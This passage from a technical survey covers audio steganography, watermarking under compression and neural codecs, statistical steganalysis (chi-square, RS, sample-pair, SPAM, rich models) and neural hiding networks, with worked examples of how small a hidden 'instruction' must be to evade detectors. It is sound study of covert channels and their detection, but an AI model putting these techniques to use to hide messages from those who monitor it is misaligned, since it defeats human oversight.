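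The inventors of echo hiding argue that echoes tend to survive lossy compression because encoders are designed to preserve a sound's natural resonances. This is plausible, but Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of audio watermarks, class echo hiding as a time-domain method, and they describe such methods as simple and often not robust. Echo hiding is also not very secret, since anybody can compute a cepstrum and look for peaks that recur at the same two delays.

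### Spread spectrum

Here the secret key generates a long sequence *p* of +1s and −1s that sounds like faint hiss. Alice adds it to the recording at a low strength *a* to send a 1 and subtracts it to send a 0. Bob generates the same sequence, multiplies it by the recording sample by sample, and averages the products. The hidden sequence matches Bob's copy, so it contributes +*a* to the average for a 1 and −*a* for a 0. The music is unrelated to the sequence, so its contributions mostly cancel.

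Bender and colleagues kept the hiss to roughly 0.5 per cent of the recording's range and sent 4 bits a second. To see why the rate is so low, take a strength of 160 steps and music whose samples typically lie 3,000 steps from zero. A quarter of a second contains 11,025 samples. After averaging, the music still contributes about

3,000 / √11,025 ≈ 29 steps,

and 160 is more than five times as much, so Bob will almost never misread a bit. If Alice sent 400 bits a second, each would have only 110 samples, the music would contribute about 286 steps, and Bob would get more than a quarter of the bits wrong.

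Each bit is spread over thousands of samples and all frequencies, which makes it hard to remove without the key. If compression destroyed half of the sequence, Bob's average would fall to about 80, which is still nearly three times what the music contributes. He would misread about one bit in 400, and an error-correcting code could fix those errors.

The method is vulnerable to changes in timing. If the recording shifts by a single sample against Bob's sequence, the +1s and −1s no longer line up and the average drops to the level of the music. Bob can easily correct a shift of the whole recording by trying different starting points. But if the speed changes by 1 per cent, the recording slips by another sample against his sequence every hundred samples, so he must first work out the speed and undo the change.

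### How masking limits the strength of a change

A constant hiss is easiest to hear in quiet passages, so Bender and colleagues also tried varying its strength with the loudness of the recording, up to 2 per cent of the range. Later methods adjust the strength separately for each frequency band, using the same calculation that MP3 encoders use to predict what people won't hear.

The encoder takes a short window of sound and divides its spectrum into bands that match the resolution of human hearing, about 100 hertz wide in the bass and several thousand at the top. It estimates how much sound each band can mask within itself and in neighbouring bands. Masking reaches further towards higher frequencies than towards lower ones, and it also depends on the kind of sound. As a rule of thumb, noise is inaudible if it is at least about 6 decibels quieter than another noise in the same band, but it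 must be about 20 decibels quieter than a pure tone. A change can therefore have up to half the amplitude of a hiss or a cymbal, but only a tenth that of a flute note. The encoder combines these effects into a *masking threshold* for each band, which it never sets below the faintest sound people can hear in silence. Alice can then scale her sequence to stay just under the threshold.

A loud sound also masks quieter sounds just before and after it, which gives someone hiding bits a little more room. The masking lasts for a tenth of a second or more after the loud sound but covers only a few milliseconds before it, so it is better to place a change after a drumbeat than before one.

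Some neural methods are trained with a simpler version of the same rule. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) train a network with a penalty that divides each change by the square root of the sound's strength at that time and frequency. The same change is therefore penalized ten times as much where the sound is a hundred times weaker.

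The encoder also uses the threshold to determine what to discard. Bender and colleagues noted in 1995 that compression is likely to remove data hidden in gaps in human perception. Alice can place her change close to the threshold and hope that enough of it survives compression, or she can hide the message in the compressed file.

### Inside MP3 and AAC files

The best-known program of the second kind is MP3Stego, from the late 1990s. It uses a loop in the MP3 encoder. For each block of sound, the encoder rounds the frequency values and counts how many bits they take. If there are too many, it rounds more coarsely and counts again until the block fits. A second loop checks the distortion against the masking threshold.

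*MP3stego*, on the information hiding homepage, explains how the program alters the first loop. The loop can stop only when the block's length is even for a hidden 0 or odd for a hidden 1. Suppose a block may have at most 764 bits and Alice wants to send a 0. The first attempt gives 790 bits, which is too long. The second gives 761, where a normal encoder would stop, but 761 is odd. The third gives 747, also odd, and the fourth gives 732, which is even, so the program keeps that version. Bob only has to look at the lengths of the blocks that the key selects.

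Westfeld (2003), in *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, found that the program sometimes needs 12 to 18 attempts to get the parity right. Each attempt makes the sound slightly worse, though he thought it would take "golden ears" to notice. The capacity is less than 0.1 per cent of the file. By his figures, about 1,400 bytes fit into 3 megabytes, or about three minutes of music, which is 60 bits a second. The changes are large for such a small payload, and he could detect even an empty message from how block lengths vary.

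The message survives as long as the file is unchanged. Decoding the file to WAV and compressing it again erases the message, because the encoder sets new block lengths.

*Digital Watermarking for MPEG Audio Layer 2* (1999) describes a method for a close relative of MP3 that uses only the scale factors, the numbers that set the volume of a group of frequencies. Later methods for MP3 and AAC are adaptive, like those for images. Both formats write the rounded values as codewords of varying length, and some codewords of equal length stand for nearly the same sound. Swapping two such codewords hides a bit without changing the length of the block, so it avoids the trace that Westfeld found. The program uses the masking threshold to give each possible swap a penalty, and a syndrome-trellis code to select which swaps to make.

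An encoder can also guide embedding in uncompressed sound. One such method compresses a copy of the recording with AAC and makes its changes mainly where the encoder discarded a lot. This puts the message where AAC will remove it. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *FGAS* and found that 50.01 per cent of the bits were correct after AAC compression, about what random guessing would give. Three other adaptive methods did no better.

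### Neural methods

Neural networks can be trained to make changes that are both hard to notice and able to survive processing. Some can hide far more than a short text. *WavInWav* (2025) uses an invertible network, which can also run backwards, to hide one speech recording in another and recover it.

Yan and colleagues use an untrained network, which Alice and Bob both fill with the same random numbers, generated from their key. Alice then adjusts a small perturbation until the network turns it into her message. In a stronger version, she also applies noise, filtering, and simulated MP3 and AAC compression during the search, and keeps only perturbations that still work. At 0.1 bits per sample, or 1,600 bits a second, 89.7 per cent of the bits were correct after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits a second and 87.4 per cent after AAC. MP3 compression at 16 kilobits a second reduced the accuracy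 to 66 per cent.

With one bit in ten wrong, a 320-bit message would almost never arrive intact, so Alice needs an error-correcting code. In theory, such a code could deliver about 800 bits per second after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, far more than echoes or spread spectrum. The serious drawback is that Bob has to subtract the original recording before he can read anything, so he must have a copy or be able to generate one.

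Watermarking methods don't need the original recording but carry much less data, often 16 bits in a clip. Their hardest test is now the *neural codec*, a network that reduces speech to a short list of codes and generates a new waveform from them. The new waveform sounds the same but may lack details that the codes don't capture, whereas an MP3 decoder returns a damaged version of the original waveform. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) reports that watermarks generally become harder to detect as the codec's bitrate falls, even while the sound stays good.

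Brulec and colleagues' method, DeltaMark, converts three seconds of speech into the internal values of the codec EnCodec, adds a watermark pattern that depends only on the message, and converts the result back into sound. They compared it with AudioSeal, an established watermark that alters the waveform. The table shows how often all 16 bits arrived intact.

| Processing | DeltaMark | AudioSeal |
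|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 100% |
| MP3, 32 kbit/s | 96.5% | 100% |
| AAC, 64 kbit/s | 96.6% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbit/s | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| EnCodec, 12 kbit/s | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | 37.0% | 0.1% |
| DAC, a codec neither had trained on | 56.5–76.1% | 48.3–89.9% |
| TiCodec, likewise | 0% | 0% |

DeltaMark gives up some sound quality for this. On PESQ, a speech-quality score with a maximum of about 4.5, it scores 3.32, while AudioSeal scores 4.48. Much of the loss comes from EnCodec, since audio passed through it scores 3.89 even without a watermark.

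*NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) spreads 16 bits over all eight layers of another codec's representation, with better results. After compression with EnCodec at 6 kilobits a second, the better of its two versions recovered 98 per cent of the bits, compared with 61 per cent for AudioSeal. If errors are independent, 98 per cent of bits means that about 72 per cent of whole 16-bit messages arrive intact. After WavTokenizer, a codec that compresses even more heavily, every method tested recovered 50 to 55 per cent of the bits, which is close to guessing. Resampling did almost no harm to any of them, but changing the speed by up to a fifth reduced NeuMark to 82 per cent and AudioSeal to 52 per cent.

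### Playback through air

When a loudspeaker plays a recording and a microphone picks it up, the sound gains background noise and room echoes, and both devices alter the balance of frequencies. Their clocks also differ slightly. An ordinary difference of 50 parts per million shifts the recording by about two samples every second.

Wen and colleagues reproduced nine watermarking methods and found that none had originally been reported to survive playback and re-recording. They tested the methods against 22 kinds of attack, and no method survived them all. Digital tests of single effects also suggest that watermarks are hard to recover after sound travels through air. When Brulec and colleagues added white noise 20 decibels below the speech, they recovered 62 per cent of DeltaMark's messages and 35 per cent of AudioSeal's.

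In the comparison below, the entries for the neural methods are measured results, except in the last column. Most other entries follow from how the methods work.

| Method | Capacity | Audibility | Lossy compression | Resampling | Playback through air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSB replacement | 44,100 bits/s | Noise 90 dB below the loudest tone | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Phase coding | 8–32 bits/s | Inaudible if neighbouring frequencies shift together | Badly damaged | Can survive if Bob restores the original rate | Unlikely to survive |
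| Echo hiding | About 16 bits/s with segments of 1/16 s | Slightly richer sound | Often survives, according to its inventors | Survives if Bob rescales the delays | Possible, but the room adds echoes of its own |
| Spread spectrum | About 4 bits/s | Faint hiss, inaudible below the masking threshold | Survives in part | Survives if Bob restores the timing | Possible if Bob corrects for the clocks |
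| MP3Stego | About 60 bits/s | Very hard to hear | Lost on recompression | Lost | Lost |
| FGAS, robust version | 1,600 bits/s before error correction | Limited to 0.1% of full scale | 87–90% of bits at 128 kbit/s or more | 93–95% of bits if the length is restored | Unknown |
| DeltaMark | 16 bits in 3 s | Some loss of quality, much of it from the codec | 97% of messages after MP3 or AAC, 0–84% after neural codecs | 97% of messages | Unknown |

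## Detecting hidden bits by statistics

The warden never sees Alice's cover to compare it with the file she sends, so he looks for a regularity that nearly all photographs or recordings share and that embedding disturbs. *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* (Pevný, Bas and Fridrich, 2010) explains where many of these regularities come from. The sensor in a digital camera produces noise that is largely independent from one pixel to the next. The camera then interpolates colours, removes noise and applies filters. These steps mix neighbouring pixels, so the noise left in the finished picture has a local pattern. Alice makes her changes after this processing, and they don't follow the pattern.

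### The chi-square test

The oldest of these tests relies on the fact that LSB replacement only swaps values within fixed pairs, such as 100 and 101. Suppose that 600 pixels in a photograph have the value 100 and 400 have the value 101. If Alice hides a bit in every pixel, each of these 1,000 pixels gets a random last bit, so about 500 end up with each value. The same happens to 102 and 103 and to every other pair. Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, used this evening out of the counts to detect hidden messages.

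For a message that fills only a share *q* of the pixels, Pak (2013), in *IDC Lecture 15*, gives the expected number of pixels with the value 100, which in this example is

(1 − *q*/2) × 600 + (*q*/2) × 400.

With half the pixels in use, the counts drift to 550 and 450.

The warden doesn't know the original counts, but embedding doesn't change their sum of 1,000, so he knows a full message would bring both close to 500. For a pair with counts *a* and *b*, he can measure the gap as (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*). The original counts give 40. A full message gives 1 on average, because the two counts still differ slightly by chance. He adds up the results for all pairs and compares the total with the chi-square distribution, which describes how such sums vary by chance. With 100 pairs, a full message gives a total of about 100, rarely below 70 or above 130. An ordinary photograph usually gives a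 much higher total.

Some programs fill the pixels in order from the top of the picture. The warden can test the first 1 per cent of the pixels, then the first 2 per cent, and so on. The total stays low while all the tested pixels hold part of the message and climbs once the test goes past its end, so he also learns the message's length. The test also works on JSteg, which has the same weakness in JPEG coefficients.

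If Alice uses a key to scatter a short message, no part of the picture has message bits in every pixel. A message in a tenth of the pixels changes counts of 600 and 400 to 590 and 410, which an untouched photograph could just as well have. Her 320-bit instruction changes each count by about 0.03. Westfeld later grouped pixel values with hash functions before testing them and could detect messages of about 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images, which is still a large payload.

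Some steganographers responded to the chi-square test by skipping certain groups of pixels, so that the counts it examines would not change. In *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis*, Böhme and Westfeld used the preserved counts to detect such messages. Their method detected them more reliably than the chi-square test detects the same message scattered by plain LSB replacement.

### RS analysis

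The chi-square test ignores where the pixels are. *RS analysis*, from 2001, compares neighbours, and it can estimate the length of a scattered message.

The warden divides the picture into small groups, say four pixels in a row, and measures the roughness of each group by adding up the differences between neighbours. For 120, 122, 123 and 125, this is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Then he changes the two middle pixels in one of two ways:

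- The *ordinary flip* swaps values within the pairs that LSB replacement uses, such as 122 and 123. The group becomes 120, 123, 122, 125, and its roughness rises to 7.
- The *shifted flip* swaps values within the pairs in between, such as 121 and 122, or 123 and 124. The group becomes 120, 121, 124, 125, and its roughness stays at 5.

A group is *regular* if the flip makes it rougher and *singular* if the flip makes it smoother. Small random changes usually make a photograph rougher, so regular groups outnumber singular ones. In an untouched picture, the margin is about the same for both flips, because the shifted flip does what the ordinary flip would do if every pixel were one step brighter.

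LSB replacement breaks this balance. If embedding has raised a pixel from 154 to 155, the ordinary flip restores it to 154, while the shifted flip moves it to 156, two steps from its original value. As the message grows, the regular groups' lead shrinks under the ordinary flip and grows under the shifted flip. The lead under the ordinary flip disappears when every pixel carries a bit.

To estimate the length, the warden needs a second measurement, which he gets by inverting every last digit in the picture. Suppose he finds these leads, in percentage points:

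| | Picture as received | All last digits inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flip | 24 | −24 |
| Shifted flip | 32 | 48 |

He draws a line through each pair of results, with the received picture at position 0 and the inverted one at position 1. The two lines meet at −1/8. The leads are equal there, so this must be the cover's position. The lead under the ordinary flip reaches zero at 1/2, the position of a full message. The received picture is 1/8 from the cover and a full message is 5/8 from it, so the message fills a fifth of the pixels. In real pictures, the results for the ordinary flip follow a curve, so the program fits a parabola to them and solves a quadratic equation.

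On 331 small greyscale photographs with nothing hidden in them, the estimates scattered around zero with a standard deviation of half a per cent of the pixels. The method's inventors concluded that it cannot detect payloads below about 0.005 bits per pixel in good-quality images. Alice's instruction is 16 times smaller than that. Noisy pictures give less accurate estimates, and so do small ones, because they contain fewer groups. (The safe payload does not grow in proportion to the size of the picture, a result known as the square root law.)

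### Sample-pair analysis

In *Detection of LSB Steganography via Sample Pair Analysis*, Dumitrescu, Wu and Wang (2003) based a similar method on a simpler regularity. When the values of two neighbouring pixels differ by one, one value is even and the other is odd. In a photograph, the even value is the larger in about half of these pairs, since nothing in the scene favours even numbers.

Photographs contain many pairs of equal neighbouring pixels, such as 100 and 100. LSB replacement can turn this pair into 100 and 101, where the larger value is odd, but never into 99 and 100, where it is even. Equal pairs therefore add to the number of pairs whose larger value is odd, but not to the number whose larger value is even.

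Suppose that the cover has 800 pairs of each kind and Alice fills a fifth of the pixels. With plausible numbers of other pairs, there are now 836 with the larger value odd (*Y*) and 760 with the larger value even (*X*). The warden also counts the pairs that differ by 0 and by 2, here *D*<sub>0</sub> = 964 and *D*<sub>2</sub> = 1,200. Finally, he removes the last binary digit from every value and counts the pairs that are then equal, *C*<sub>0</sub> = 1,800, and those that then differ by one, *C*<sub>1</sub> = 2,400. LSB replacement cannot change these last two numbers. The payload *p*, in bits per pixel, satisfies

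(2*C*<sub>0</sub> − *C*<sub>1</sub>) *p*²/4 − (2*D*<sub>0</sub> − *D*<sub>2</sub> + 2*Y* − 2*X*) *p*/2 + *Y* − *X* = 0,

which in this case is 300*p*² − 440*p* + 76 = 0. The smaller solution is 0.2, the payload Alice used. The equation follows from the chance that embedding flips neither, one or both of the last digits in a pair. A practical program combines such equations for many odd differences, because chance imbalances between the two kinds of pair then tend to cancel.

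Dumitrescu and colleagues tested the method on 29 images and found an average error of 0.023 in the estimated payload. When they flagged every image with an estimate above 0.018, they missed 11 per cent of the images carrying 0.03 hidden bits per pixel and none of those carrying 0.05 or more. But they also flagged four of the 29 clean images, or 14 per cent. The set is too small to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, but flagging one clean image in seven would be far too many for a mail filter.

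RS analysis performed almost identically in the same comparison. Dumitrescu and colleagues explain this mathematically by showing that RS analysis with groups of only two pixels relies on the same balance between even and odd values.

They also considered an Alice who knows the test and avoids pixels whose neighbours have nearly the same value. This helped her very little. The warden still missed only 0.7 per cent of the images at 0.05 bits per pixel, and at 0.03 he missed fewer than when she didn't avoid such pixels. Avoiding smooth areas more strictly leaves Alice fewer pixels in which to hide her message.

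### Why LSB matching escapes these tests

LSB matching defeats both methods because it moves values down as often as up. When it changes one of two equal neighbours, the larger value in the pair is as likely to be even as odd, so *X* and *Y* stay balanced and the estimated payload stays near zero. The two flips in RS analysis also become equivalent, since the ordinary flip restores a 154 that has become 155 and the shifted flip restores one that has become 153.

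LSB matching leaves a trace by smoothing the histogram. At the full embedding rate, the new count for a value is about half its old count plus a quarter of each neighbour's. If the values 99, 100 and 101 occurred 400, 600 and 400 times, the count for 100 falls to about 500. This trace is difficult to detect reliably because some photographs have smooth histograms to begin with.

An early detector measured this smoothing in colour pictures but did not work on greyscale ones. Ker (2005), in *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images*, adapted it to greyscale in two ways. The first compares the picture with a smaller copy of itself. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of Alice's noise, so the copy gives the warden a rough idea of what the cover's histogram looked like. The second uses a histogram of neighbouring pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. Ker found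 these detectors far more reliable than earlier ones, but they are still much less precise than sample-pair analysis is on LSB replacement.

### Learning from many small regularities

Later detectors compute hundreds or thousands of statistics, called *features*, from each picture instead of relying on one regularity and one formula. To build such a detector, the warden collects photographs, hides messages in copies of them, and trains a program called a classifier to tell the two sets apart by their features.

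Pevný and colleagues designed a set of features for detecting LSB matching, called SPAM, for "subtractive pixel adjacency matrix". The warden first removes most of the picture's content by subtracting from each pixel the value of the pixel to its right, which leaves the *residual*. For example, a row of pixels with the values 100, 101, 103, 102 and 102 leaves the differences −1, −2, 1 and 0. This works because the size of these differences depends very little on how bright the pixels are, which Pevný and colleagues checked on about 10,700 photographs.

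The warden next applies *truncation*, keeping only differences from −3 to 3 because they are by far the most common and the easiest to measure reliably. For every two successive differences, he computes how often each possible third one follows, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 numbers. He repeats the count in eight directions and averages the horizontal and vertical results into one set and the diagonal results into another, for 686 features in all.

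In a flat area, three successive differences between neighbouring pixels may be 0, 0, 0. If Alice raises one of the pixels, they might become 0, −1, 1. Noise in the photograph also produces this pattern, but neighbouring pixels often share part of their noise, whereas Alice's change affects only one. A single occurrence is not evidence of a hidden message, but many such changes across a million pixels shift the proportions of these patterns.

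Pevný and colleagues tested SPAM on LSB matching at 0.25 and 0.5 bits per pixel, using photographs from 23 cameras, small rescaled pictures, film scans and compressed JPEGs. SPAM had the lowest error in every test, about a third of the best earlier detector's. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, so SPAM's typical error was below about 0.17. Previously compressed pictures were the easiest to classify and noisy film scans the hardest. A simpler version of SPAM with 162 features beat one with 578 that included larger pixel differences, so adding features did not always improve detection.

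Accuracy dropped significantly when the test pictures came from a source not in the training set. Training on a mixture of all four sources recovered most of the loss, but the error was still about 0.04 higher than that of a detector specialised in one source. This sensitivity, known as cover-source mismatch, affects detectors of LSB matching much more than detectors of LSB replacement.

SPAM also works on JPEGs once the warden decompresses them. On ten JPEG embedding methods, it was usually less accurate than features designed for JPEG coefficients, but it was more accurate on YASS, which was designed to evade those features and noticeably distorts the picture.

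### Rich models

Adaptive embedding made detection harder again. HUGO, for instance, chooses the changes that least disturb a description of the picture with about ten million dimensions. In *Steganalysis in high dimensions*, Kodovský and Fridrich (2011) concluded that detectors also had to measure many more statistics.

The best-known result is the *spatial rich model*, or SRM, which Binghamton University's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* lists with 34,671 features in 106 groups. SPAM predicts each pixel from a single neighbour, while SRM uses many predictors, because one that works well along an edge may fail in grass. One residual adds the left and right neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel, so values of 50, 53 and 54 in a row give 50 + 54 − 106 = −2. Other residuals use a square of surrounding pixels, or take the smallest or largest of several prediction errors.

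The program then processes each kind of residual in three steps:

1. It divides the values by a step size and rounds them. Larger steps let it measure rougher areas, where most residuals would otherwise be out of range.
2. It truncates the results to the five values from −2 to 2, so that anything above 2 counts as 2.
3. It counts how often each combination of four adjacent values occurs. These are *co-occurrence counts*, and there are 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 possible combinations.

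A combination and its mirror image should be equally common, so the program merges their counts, which reduces the 625 combinations to 325. For some residuals it can also merge positive and negative versions, which leaves 169 for the horizontal direction and 169 for the vertical, or 338 together. With 89 groups of 325 features and 17 groups of 338, the total is 34,671 features.

Pevný and colleagues used a support vector machine, which becomes too slow at this size. In theory, its training time grows with the cube of the number of pictures and in proportion to the number of features. Kodovský and Fridrich replaced it with an *ensemble classifier*, made up of many simple classifiers. Each receives a random selection of the features and a random sample of the training pictures, and finds the weighted sum of its features that best separates covers from stego images. They then classify new pictures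 by majority vote.

Each simple classifier may be only slightly better than guessing. If 51 of them were each right 60 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 93 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because the classifiers learn from the same pictures, so their mistakes overlap. In *Steganalysis by Ensemble Classifiers with Boosting by Regression, and Post-Selection of Features*, Chaumont and Kouider (2012) treated the ensemble as the state of the art and tried to improve it by adjusting how each classifier contributes.

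The 2010 contest built around HUGO tested such methods against adaptive embedding. Its organisers published BOSSbase, a collection of about 9,000 greyscale photographs of 512 by 512 pixels, which became the field's standard test set. Entrants had to decide which of 1,000 other pictures contained a HUGO message at 0.4 bits per pixel, more than 1,000 times the rate of Alice's instruction. In early 2011 the winners, a team from Binghamton University, classified 80.3 per cent correctly, a detection error of about 0.2.

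A few years later, detectors began to use the costs that adaptive methods assign to changing each pixel. Alice computes these costs from the cover, but the stego image is so similar that the warden can compute nearly the same ones. If he estimates that she changes 21 per cent of the pixels in the foliage and half a per cent of those in the sky, he can give the foliage more weight when he counts. In *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images*, Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues (2014) built this weighting into SRM and found that even imprecise knowledge of the change probabilities substantially improved detection of three adaptive methods. Methods that concentrated their changes too heavily seemed more vulnerable than those that spread them more evenly, so Alice gains by hiding in texture only if she doesn't put nearly all her changes there.

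The warden can also use colour. Most cameras measure only one colour at each pixel and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels, so a pixel's three colour values are closely related. *Rich model for Steganalysis of color images* adds counts that combine residuals from all three colours. These counts are especially effective on pictures with traces of this calculation. They improve detection most for adaptive methods, because those methods tend to change the same pixels in every colour.

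In *Quantitative steganalysis using rich models*, Kodovský and Fridrich used the same features to train a program to predict the size of the hidden message rather than just its presence. The program outperformed earlier estimators on five embedding methods, including HUGO, nsF5 and plain LSB replacement.

### Testing sound

Sample-pair analysis works on sound without modification. Dumitrescu and colleagues present it as a method for both images and audio, although they tested it only on images. Its estimates are best when neighbouring samples have nearly the same value. In a loud 16-bit recording, neighbouring samples may differ by hundreds of steps, so the warden gets most of his evidence from quiet or slowly changing passages.

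Echo hiding leaves a trace in the cepstrum, where an echo of strength 0.4 adds a peak of 0.2 at its delay. The warden doesn't know the two delays, but he can compute the cepstrum of many short segments and average the results. Alice's delays are 44 and 57 samples, and each peak appears in about half the segments, so both average about 0.1. If the speech adds random values of around 0.03 in a single segment, averaging 320 segments reduces them to about 0.002. Real voices have lasting resonances and rooms have echoes, so the average is never flat. But two narrow peaks of similar height, with only one present in each segment, are hard to explain as part of a natural recording. Alice can make detection harder by using a weaker echo or spreading it over many delays, though a weaker echo also makes her message harder for Bob to read.

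MP3Stego makes the lengths of the compressed blocks vary more than usual because it often shortens a block that already fits. Westfeld's test of this variation could detect a payload of 0.001 per cent of the file. In a 3-megabyte file that is 30 bytes, less than Alice's 40-character instruction.

To detect small changes to the samples themselves, the warden can use a residual, usually the *second derivative*, which is the sum of the samples before and after a given sample minus twice that sample. In this residual, a 100-hertz tone recorded at 16,000 samples a second shrinks from an amplitude of 1,000 steps to about 1.5, while the noise from LSB matching at the full rate grows from about 0.7 steps to 1.7, because each change affects three successive results. The warden can then compute features from the residual, such as how often one value follows another or how its energy is distributed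 across frequencies, and train a classifier on them as he would for images.

This works well only on clean recordings. A microphone and its amplifier can easily add noise of ten steps. The second derivative amplifies this to about 24.5 steps, and a full LSB-matching message raises it only to 24.6. The warden would need to know that recording's normal noise very precisely to notice the difference.

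None of the tests requires Alice's key, but each depends on some knowledge of how she embeds:

| Test | What the warden must know or assume | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | Values change only within fixed pairs; for a short message, also where it starts | Scattering a short message |
| RS and sample pairs | LSB replacement at randomly scattered positions | Moving values up or down at random |
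| SPAM or SRM with a classifier | A similar embedding method and payload, so that he can make training examples | Unfamiliar methods or covers, and very small payloads |
| SRM with change probabilities | Roughly how Alice sets her costs | Costs he cannot estimate from the stego image |
| Averaged cepstrum | The message is in echoes with a few fixed delays | Weak echoes spread over many delays |
| MP3 block lengths | How an ordinary encoder chooses the length of a block | Hiding bits without changing the lengths |
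| Second derivative with a classifier | A similar embedding method, and recordings with similar noise | Noisy recordings |

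## Neural networks that hide and neural networks that detect

In the methods described so far, people designed both the rules for hiding bits and the statistics for finding them. Neural networks can learn both from examples. A network for images consists mainly of layers of small filters like those in HILL, but training sets their weights. Training starts with random weights, measures the network's error on a few pictures, changes every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

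### Training an encoder and a decoder together

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, trained three networks together. The *encoder* takes a cover and a message and produces a stego image of the same size. The *decoder* takes the stego image and produces the message. The *adversary* serves as the warden and is trained to distinguish covers from stego images.

The encoder filters the cover and then attaches a copy of the whole message to every pixel, so that any part of the picture can carry any bit. More filters combine the filtered cover and the message into the stego image. The decoder filters this image until it has one map for each bit, averages each map over the whole picture, and computes the bits from these averages. The averaging lets the decoder read pictures of any size, including cropped ones.

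For a cover *x*, a stego image *y*, a message *m* and a decoded message *m*′, the encoder and decoder minimise

‖*m* − *m*′‖² / *L* + λ<sub>1</sub> ‖*x* − *y*‖² / *N* + λ<sub>2</sub> log(1 − *p*),

where *L* is the number of bits, *N* is the number of pixel values, and *p* is the adversary's estimate of the probability that *y* is an innocent cover. The first term punishes wrong bits, the second visible changes, and the third changes that the adversary notices. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the balance. The adversary trains at the same time, so the encoder has to keep fooling a detector that keeps improving.

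In one version, each block of 16 by 16 grey pixels carried 52 bits, or about 0.2 bits per pixel. The decoder misread fewer than one bit in 100,000. Alice's 320-bit instruction would fit in seven blocks.

Zhu and colleagues then tested secrecy with an existing detector that used 250 covers and 250 stego images. It was right 98 per cent of the time when its training examples came from Alice's own encoder, but only 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when they came from five other encoders with different random starting weights. The same detector reached 70 per cent on HUGO and 68 per cent on WOW and S-UNIWARD. The weights therefore acted as a kind of key, but they protect Alice only while they are secret. If she downloads a published encoder, the warden can download it too. The result also comes from a single detector, and stronger ones have since done much better on this method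 when they had matching examples.

SteganoGAN, from 2019, also hides bits with jointly trained networks and an adversary. In 2017, Shumeet Baluja had used a pair of networks to hide one colour photograph inside another of the same size. The payload is therefore as large as the cover, at 24 bits per pixel, which is nearly 80,000 times the rate of Alice's instruction. Bob doesn't need to recover every bit, because a slightly blurred picture is still recognisable. Baluja was open about the trade-off, writing that "we do not attempt to conceal the existence of a hidden message" (quoted in Mallet and Bas, 2026, *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*).

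### Simulating compression during training

An encoder whose pictures go straight to the decoder during training is not trained to make the message withstand damage. Zhu and colleagues therefore placed a *noise layer* between the two, which blurs or crops the picture or replaces some of its pixels with those of the cover. The encoder then learns to make changes that survive this damage.

JPEG compression is harder to include in training because it rounds coefficients. If a coefficient moves from 3.1 to 3.2, the encoder still stores 3, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which change would help. Zhu and colleagues replaced the rounding with cruder damage that has a usable gradient. One version keeps only the 25 brightness coefficients, out of 64 in each block, that represent the coarsest patterns, and sets the rest to zero. Another removes coefficients at random, most often those that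 JPEG rounds most heavily. With either version, the network learns to put the message into the patterns that JPEG preserves.

The test used 30-bit messages hidden in colour pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. After real JPEG compression, a decoder trained without noise got 50 per cent of the bits right, no better than guessing. Training with simulated compression raised this to 85 per cent. If the errors are independent, fewer than one message in a hundred arrives intact even then, so the sender still needs a strong error-correcting code. The sender also has to change the picture more. The PSNR of the brightness values fell from 44.6 to about 30 decibels, which means that the squared error grew about 28 times.

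*Image Generation Network for Covert Transmission in Online Social Network* (2022) points out that real JPEG files use many different step sizes, so a network can adapt too closely to the simulation and fail on real files. Later methods mix real and simulated compression in training, or train the encoder and decoder separately. A third approach applies actual JPEG compression to the picture, then adds the difference between the compressed and uncompressed versions back to the picture as constant noise. The decoder then receives real JPEG damage, while the gradient passes through the addition unchanged.

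### Invertible networks

Baluja's two networks have to learn hiding and recovery separately. An invertible network uses the same weights for both, because every step in it can run backwards. It processes the cover *c* and the secret picture *s* side by side, in blocks of the form

*c*′ = *c* + φ(*s*),
*s*′ = *s* · exp(σ(ρ(*c*′))) + η(*c*′),

where φ, ρ and η are small networks and σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1.

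Suppose a cover value is 50 and a secret value is 20. If φ gives 2 for the secret value, the cover value becomes 50 + 2 = 52. If the factor and offset computed from 52 are 1.5 and −28, the secret value becomes 20 × 1.5 − 28 = 2. To go back, the program starts with 52 and 2. The 52 gives the same factor and offset as before, so the secret value was (2 + 28) / 1.5 = 20. For 20, φ gives 2 again, so the cover value was 52 − 2 = 50. The small networks never have to run backwards, so they can be as complicated as the designer likes.

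HiNet, from 2021, chains 16 such blocks. It works on wavelet coefficients, which separate a picture's broad shapes from its fine detail. After the last block, Alice sends the cover half as the stego image and throws the other half away. Bob substitutes random noise for the missing half and runs the network backwards. Training therefore has to make the discarded half nearly irrelevant to recovery while keeping the stego image close to the cover. DeepMIH extends the method to hide several pictures.

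Mallet and Bas found two weaknesses in these methods. They use no secret key, and HiNet recovers the hidden picture well even when the missing half is all zeros, so anybody with the published network can read the message. The changes to the cover also follow the broad shapes of the hidden picture closely enough to show it.

This leaves a mixture of two pictures, and statisticians have long had ways to separate mixtures. Mallet and Bas split each colour picture into 12 wavelet bands, selected two weak components that contained little of the cover's main structure, and separated these into two statistically independent parts. They described each part by its mean, spread, skewness and kurtosis. Using only these eight numbers, a classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time on HiNet, 83 per cent on DeepMIH and 85 per cent on PRIS, another invertible method.

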